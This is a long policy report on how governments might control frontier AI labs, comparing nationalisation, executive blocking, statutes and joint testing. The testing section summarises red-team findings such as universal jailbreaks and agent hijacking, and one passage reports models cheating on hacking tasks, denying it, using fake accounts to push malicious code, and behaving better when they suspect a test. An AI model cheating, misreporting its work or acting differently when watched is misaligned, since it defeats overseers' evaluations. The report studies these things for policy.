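Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would nationalize the companies only after they fail. Research would go to bodies like the national laboratories, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. Waiting would avoid Belfield's objection that buying the labs would cost trillions of dollars, but the plan offers no protection while the labs are thriving, which is when they are most likely to release something dangerous. In June they had preferred what Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) calls an AI Public Option, in which public institutions would develop and run their own models, but this would leave private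 labs as free as before.

Smaller stakes have attracted more interest from people in power. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Although Tech Policy Press's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that small, non-voting stakes could help make AI companies more legitimate, such stakes would bring the government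 money but no power to stop a release.

Even with a large stake, government might not judge models more strictly. Senator Sanders wants the fund to pay for health care, education and housing, and its value would rise with the companies' share prices. A government that depended on that income would have a reason to approve a profitable model too easily. It would still have better incentives than a private owner, since the public would also suffer the damage, but ownership would give it a conflict of interest when the aim was to take the decision away from people who profit from it.

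### Can a government seize what makes a lab good?

jhallard thinks that taking over a lab could destroy what the government wanted from it. A lab's buildings and chips resemble those of heavy industry, but nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the kind of know-how that people cannot fully write down, and a few specific researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they can walk across the street. Many are already rich, and care more about the mission than about another million dollars. Meta hired top researchers with packages in the tens of millions and, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still had not rejoined the leaders.

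jhallard follows this through in an imagined conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, based on their real dispute of February 2026. The government first wins access to an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then gets the newest one, and finds that the model itself refuses some military requests. So it compels the company to train a version without the refusals. That takes twice as long as it should, because people have stopped working late. Three or four important researchers leave. Investors begin to worry about political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, and security clearances slow the work further. By the end, officials control a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

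This is explicitly a thought experiment, but China offers some real-world evidence that points the same way. Beijing can coerce companies far more easily than Washington can, yet The Cairo Review finds that the Chinese government prefers to steer private labs through procurement, computing power and standards. Its policy documents show concern about attracting talent and supporting private firms. If a state with so few legal obstacles holds back from seizing its labs, the drawbacks of seizing them are probably large.

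Supporters of a takeover have replies of mixed quality to the objection that staff would leave. Schneier and Sanders would cut pay to civil service levels and let unhappy staff go, which is sensible only if private labs can no longer afford to hire them. Aschenbrenner expected researchers on The Project to accept constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", but people who foresee that may quit before it starts. The best reply comes from jhallard, who notes that the labs are trying to automate their own research. Pressure breaks a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people, but one run by 15 executives and a lot of software is more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government that waits might therefore gain control with much less disruption, although nobody knows whether the last few dozen researchers can be replaced.

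This does little to weaken the narrower case for blocking releases. The government does not need a lab's best researchers to forbid a release, nor does it need the lab to stay ahead of its rivals. Resentful staff may tell officials less next time, which is a real harm but a smaller one than wrecking the company.

### Knowing what to stop, and having the power to stop it

Blocking requires officials to choose the right target. jhallard argues that they can observe test scores, audit trails and a company's eagerness to please, but not which team is about to make the next advance. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, makes a broader objection. Thierer argues that once the state owns or directs AI companies, officials have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and political judgement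 replaces competition. He would deal with the risks through broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument applies mainly to ownership and favouritism. Officials don't have to pick the best AI company to stop one model because it can attack power stations. They can also make labs disclose what they know, as Biden's order did, and hire people who understand the answers, as Britain has. If officials block a model needlessly, defenders go without the tool, but officials can lift the block once they see the error. They cannot undo a successful attack on a hospital. That difference is a reason to allow short blocks on incomplete evidence. Long blocks need better evidence because the harm to legitimate users keeps growing.

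Foreign developers are a harder problem because an American order does not bind a Chinese lab. Just Security points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw the model. Unpredictable American restrictions may even help Chinese developers, because customers abroad will value a model that Washington cannot switch off. But coordination with American labs does not bind DeepSeek either, so foreign developers are no reason to prefer coordination. Only governments can negotiate with Beijing or control the export of chips. Blocking an American model can still give defenders months before a foreign equivalent appears, and that delay is worthwhile if they use it to fix their systems.

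The law also favours blocking over taking control. Congress has already given the executive export control powers, and the Commerce Department used them on Anthropic's model. A takeover would face challenges under the steel seizure ruling of 1952 and the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would be very hard to defend in court. Even the Defense Production Act may not let the government force a company to make a product that does not yet exist, such as a model retrained to drop its refusals. jhallard replies that a sufficiently determined government can change the law. Perhaps it can, but that would usually take an act of Congress, and passing one would use up the time that emergency action was meant to save.

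### Evidence that would support acting alone

The best evidence for blocking would be a case in which officials stopped a model over the lab's objections and outside experts later confirmed a serious danger that the lab had missed or played down. The evidence would be stronger if the lab had been stalling, or if attackers were close to exploiting the flaw. If the lab would have fixed the problem within days of a phone call, the case would support coordination instead. Testing the claim about credible threats would require finding out whether, after one lab is punished, the others report more bad news to the government or only involve their lawyers more.

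The case for state control would be stronger if researchers stayed and models kept improving after a government coerced a lab. Anthropic is the natural first case to examine because it had disputes with both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026. But even if it kept its staff through both, that would not prove that a lab could survive a takeover. Proving that would require a government to direct a frontier lab for several years without losing the people who make it work, and no government has yet tried.

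## The case for public law over private deals and executive discretion

Some critics of both voluntary deals and executive command want a legislature to set out what developers must do, when the government may stop a model and how a company can challenge that decision. They think deals and executive command both leave the rules unwritten and let a handful of people decide each case. Most expect officials and labs to keep working together under such a law, but they don't want public safety to depend on both sides being willing to cooperate.

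### What goes wrong when nobody publishes the rules

This complaint comes from the right as well as the left. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Its author had predicted that Executive Order 14409 would work as a compulsory licensing scheme. *What Should Be Done* objected that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Even the administration, it said, did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. A lab in that position has no standard to comply with, so it can only ask for approval and hope that officials agree.

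Heath, in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, thinks the order could make the labs and the White House more powerful together, so it is a mistake to ask only how far it restricts the labs. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify when everyone else gets the model, so in theory a model could be limited to a small group indefinitely. It has agencies design this scheme "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The White House gains control over who receives a valuable technology, while the leading labs gain official approval and some protection from competitors. According to Heath, the law firm A&O Shearman was soon urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

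Heath concedes that the order may come to nothing, but the argument helps explain why a large company might tolerate vague rules. A lab that is confident of its access to the White House may expect to gain more by influencing officials case by case than from a statute that treats it like its rivals.

Adam Conner worries more about the president. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He also imagines them holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but the administration was also in court trying to have the company designated a "supply chain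 risk". Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the government restricted a model for security or out of hostility to the company.

Discretion also makes policy erratic. In May, Trump abandoned an earlier version of the order hours before he was due to sign it. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, and the version he signed in June allowed 30. An analysis in Lawfare called the abandoned draft about as mild as a serious response to these risks could be. It also raised the concern that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI.

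### What a statute would add

Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. An administration would have to disclose any restriction and defend it in court, whatever legal authority it relied on, and Congress might be able to override it. The same safeguards would cover models with freely downloadable weights.

He doesn't specify how dangerous a model would have to be to face a restriction or how long the restriction could last. The time limit matters more than the congressional override. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a bill, which the president can veto. Overriding a president who stood by a restriction would therefore usually take two-thirds of both houses. If restrictions expired after, say, 60 days, the president would have to persuade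 Congress to extend them.

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks the government has already built much of what a compulsory system needs. In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), she praises the order's plan for a government benchmark of hacking ability but criticises it for making the review that follows optional. A voluntary scheme works with the labs that are cooperating now, she argues, but it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Such a developer could be a reckless lab, one under a foreign adversary's control, or one that changes its mind.

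She would start with hacking because it is easier to test than most dangers. A model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't, whereas experts still dispute how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A hacking benchmark is a good way to decide which models the government should examine but a poor way to decide which ones to block, since defenders also want a model that finds flaws, and the score can't show whether the lab's safeguards will hold. The benchmark is also classified. If review became binding, Congress would need to let developers learn privately how their models scored and let a judge see the evidence, because companies would otherwise be bound by a rule they couldn't read.

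Heath disagrees with her remedy. He thinks making the present process compulsory would only entrench the companies that helped design it. A statute could avoid this by changing who writes the rules as well as making them binding. For example, it could set public criteria for trusted partners and give small developers and outside experts a right to comment.

Anthropic also asked for a statutory process in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The company has an obvious interest in written rules, because officials have just restricted it without a published one. But written rules would also protect its competitors and any company a later administration dislikes.

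### State laws that turn promises into duties

California, New York and Illinois have already combined legal duties with a good deal of cooperation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

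California doesn't specify in detail what a company's framework must promise. But once the company has published the framework, breaking it is an offence, for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed something similar in 1992, which they called enforced self-regulation. A company would write rules suited to its own business, a regulator would approve them or send them back, and violations would then be punishable by law. California left out the approval step, so a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less, and the main deterrent is public embarrassment.

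New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, addresses a different weakness in California's law by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can check whether a lab is doing what it promised, which members of the public mostly can't do by reading the lab's framework.

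The fines are small. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of a year's revenue. Executives who care about the law and the company's reputation may still take a violation seriously, as Braithwaite found in other industries. But a lab that expects to make billions from an early release will not delay it to avoid a fine this size.

### How Europe gave a voluntary code legal force

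The European Union has gone further in giving companies' cooperation legal weight. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't specify how to meet them. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to work out the details. More than 1,000 organisations and individuals contributed, including the companies that would have to follow the result. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025.

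Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it is meeting its legal duties, at least until formal European standards replace it. One that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The code therefore has legal weight even for companies that reject it, because officials compare their alternatives with it.

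By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act itself, whereas an American testing agreement places no obligations on a company that refuses to sign it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were on the market before August 2025. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to show whether it will use the strongest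 of them against a company that resists.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

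For the lab with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, which is enough to affect a decision about when to release a model.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has come closest to a binding national system in proposals it has not passed. On 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met Trump at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to approve the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

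Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz argued that this gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state rules.

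His worry about concentrated power resembles Conner's, which suggests that court review could win some conservative votes. Disagreement over state law is harder to resolve. On 14 September Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), joined by Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups, urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government to set binding standards and independent auditors to check them. By the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026), although Cruz said he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

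The proposals have since become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills on frontier AI in early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each set up a new Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most over licensing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act prescribes the least.

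| Bill and main sponsors | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Binding standards and 45 days' access before release | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Introduced in July and since revised |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release | Newly introduced |
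| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Emergency shutdown orders | Introduced in July |

The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower purpose. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. A shutdown order could stop a model already causing harm, but it would not reveal the danger before release, and it would do little once others had downloaded the model's weights. A related Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, failed in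 September when he too sought unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Compulsory testing now has support in both parties. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called for it on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, and Celeste Maloy, another Republican, is one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. But House Speaker Mike Johnson offered only to "continue to assess and further deliberate", and even a popular bill can stall if the people who control the timetable don't want it.

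### Slow legislatures and rules that go out of date

That record supports the most common objection to public law, that it arrives too late. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that governments often act only after a catastrophe. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. If the first AI catastrophe is bad enough, there may be no good opportunity to learn from it.

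After a statute passes, an agency still has to write detailed rules, usually after publishing a draft and answering public comments. Mark and Scher favour requiring approval for dangerous models, but conclude that this rulemaking process may be too slow for AI. They consider it the largest legal obstacle to an approval system, ahead of free speech. Their warning is more credible because it counts against the policy they want.

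But legislatures vary a great deal in how quickly they act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026, more than five years later. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, nine months after its introduction, and the law took effect three months later. California was quick partly because it asked companies to write their own frameworks and created no licensing agency. A stronger law would take longer, but Congress could shorten the wait by letting the regulator issue temporary rules at once and take public comments afterwards.

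Lawmakers can also act too early and write the wrong test into law. A threshold based on computing power looked sensible when larger training runs were the main way to build a better model. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new Act, and California requires a state department to review its definitions every year. These measures help only partly, because officials still have to notice the problem before someone exploits it. A capability test like the NSA's would adapt better, but only for dangers that scientists already know how to measure.

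This is a good reason to leave test scores out of the statute and let an agency set them. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act (Sen. Warner, 2026) would combine compulsion with cooperation by requiring secure testing before deployment but keeping a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

### Free speech and licensing

A licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment prevents Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from speaking instead of penalising them afterwards. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that this protection extends to what AI models write, because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and because a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data and guardrails,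 much as an editor does. A writer in Lawfare contends that language models are made of speech and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, but calls this point contestable.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* persuasively replies that it is hard to say which person is communicating through a chatbot, since a chatbot can give an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer would reject. The article accepts that some laws about AI could still be unconstitutional. A ban on models that criticise the president would plainly raise a free-speech problem, but the government could much more easily defend a rule against releasing a model that can break into power stations, because that rule concerns what the software does.

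Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged a rule requiring an export licence for his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect rules requiring approval of model releases to survive in court if they have proper procedural safeguards, but they think the government would struggle to justify a scheme for classifying AI research, which would stop scientists from publishing ideas.

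The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film licensing board. The Court held that the board had to decide within a short, fixed time and prove that any ban was justified, and that a court had to review bans promptly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights even though nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech. Conner's proposal already includes access to the courts, but Congress would have to add a deadline for decisions and make the government prove its case.

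Disclosure laws raise a different problem because they make companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state requirements may violate the First Amendment and identify California as an early test. Courts are usually lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product, but stricter when it requires opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report the theft of a model's weights is therefore probably easier to defend in court than a duty to publish views on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

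Voluntary agreements avoid most of these challenges because a company that consents has little to sue over, but executive orders to a single company do not. Bernstein's case was about an export licence, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. A court that doubted a licensing statute with deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal would have at least as much reason to doubt an export order without any of these.

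## Does joint testing find and fix dangers that a government would miss alone?

Laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements all rely on someone noticing that a model is dangerous. Government testers working with AI labs have found flaws that the labs had missed, and the labs have fixed at least some of them quickly. It is less clear that the testers needed the labs' consent, since a government can examine a product already on sale without it. Whether they needed it depends mostly on how much of the lab's private material they had to see.

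### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

In July 2025 a team from CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new flaws. In some circumstances a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The testers first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked an attack. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

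This is close to the best evidence possible, but CAISI might have found the flaws without OpenAI's consent. Although early access helped the team understand the product's design, the team later attacked the released version, which anyone could buy. With only an ordinary subscription, a government team would probably have taken longer to find the same flaws, and it could not have fixed them.

UK AISI had much deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some refusals removed, internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could examine the others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts. The two teams met about once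 a week.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests, and others described settings that let harmful material past the moderation system. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its rules, and extra training for its classifiers, but didn't say how long the repairs took. It reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

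The British government could not have done this alone. OpenAI acknowledged that testers with special access found some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. That weakens the case for joint testing a little, because a flaw that only a privileged tester can find is less urgent than one any customer might find. Such a flaw is still worth fixing, since patient attackers may eventually find it and an insider could leak the details.

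Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI similar access to the classifiers that protected its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked and could use models with full, partial or no protection. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests and built an automated system that kept improving its own attacks. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses. Another jailbreak led it to redesign the safeguards, which is better than a patch because it deals with a whole class of attacks. This account also gives no repair times.

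Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws. It found that they send in many varied reports, while expert teams with technical knowledge of the system are better at finding subtle problems. A government could pay for public reports without any lab's agreement, but those reports would be less likely to reveal the subtle problems that expert teams find.

### How far to trust the published successes

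Almost everything the public knows about these tests comes from the two companies, which both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. NIST and AISI referred readers to those posts for details. The companies therefore decided which flaws to describe. Neither listed the reports it had not acted on or the tests that found nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate how often joint testing works. The companies disclosed only one repair time, which was impressively short, and they would have had little reason to disclose a slow one.

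The posts are good evidence that the flaws existed, because the government testers could have contradicted them but recommended them instead, and because admitting that a stranger could have impersonated its customers does not flatter OpenAI. But the posts provide little evidence of how much joint testing achieves in a typical year. The testers could fill much of that gap by publishing, after each round, how many flaws they reported, how serious each was and how long the lab took to repair it. Once the flaws were repaired, this information would not help an attacker.

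### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment to see whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic also built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Because the NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified material or see the private conversations of Anthropic's customers, its staff wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level they could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked the labels. They repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

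In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of the harmful ones produced errors on 3.8% of the total. That leaves few harmless prompts for measuring false alarms. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could still label all 80 correctly by chance. Real conversations about building nuclear weapons are extremely rare, so even a much lower false-alarm rate would mean that most flagged conversations were innocent.

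The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system cleared after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing staff who did not know it was running. The company described no other successful catches, so there is no public evidence that the classifier has stopped anyone who wanted a bomb.

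Even so, this classifier is the clearest case of a safeguard that neither side could have built alone. Anthropic's engineers did not know which questions were cause for concern, and the NNSA had neither access to user traffic nor the means to screen it. A law could require every lab to run such a classifier, but government experts and lab engineers would still have to build it together. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

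### Models that suspect a test

Testing before release has since become harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognise tests. In July 2026, UK AISI examined five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). On 2 December, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The report, which drew on the institute's pre-release tests, found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

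In 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This does not mean the model changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. In its own audits, Anthropic used a stricter measure, looking inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

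A small outside experiment suggests that the change can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author called the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but Anthropic's critics are asking for this kind of measurement.

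Test awareness undermines tests of a model's conduct far more than tests of its abilities. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network can break into networks, whatever it believed at the time. It could mislead testers about its abilities only by deliberately doing worse than it can. However, a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with a customer. Alarming results are therefore still worth acting on, but clean results should reassure officials less than they used to.

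A government testing on its own would have the same problem and fewer ways to study it. To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers need to read its reasoning and preferably examine its internal workings, which takes more access than a customer gets. Test awareness therefore strengthens the case for giving testers that access, whether the lab grants it or the law requires it. It also makes monitoring after release more important, and labs do most of that monitoring.

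When a public body examines the same evidence as the lab, the public can also hear more than one explanation of it. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had behaved badly in a British test, and both found it the most aggressive of the models they examined. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested.

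### Project Glasswing and the backlog of repairs

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, used a model to protect people from flaws in other software, whereas joint testing protects them from what the model itself might do. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding such flaws. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia joined the project. Anthropic promised $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). The arrangement resembled the trusted-partner stage that Executive Order 14409 created two months later, except that Anthropic ran it.

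Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been checking the results against Anthropic's public ledger. The table gives his breakdown of the figures for 2 November 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
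| Of those listed: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Of those listed: reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: marked fixed | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The trend was worse, as the project added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

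The German site KIberblick checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's dashboard and found it too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a repair, whether or not they had replied to the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, where Glasswing may have done the most good. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it some reason to be combative. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws were still unrepaired after seven months. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, flaws were clearly found faster than they were repaired.

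There are too few people to check the flaws that AI finds. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates as genuine.

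Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic, and he took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws first or that attackers had not yet caught up, and the data can't show which explanation is right. The backlog is worrying in any case. Garrity thinks the duplicates piled up because other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and if they could find those flaws independently, attackers with a comparable model could too.

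A government with access to Mythos Preview could have run the same scans but would have hit the same bottleneck. It could do more good by paying for repairs. Anthropic's launch terms offered 25 times as much in credits for using its models as in donations to open-source security. In October it gave more defenders access to the models, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 is supposed to distribute fixes as well as find flaws. If it employed engineers to check reports and write patches, it could supply what Glasswing lacked most without needing any lab's agreement.

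### Two labs and a weakness in encryption

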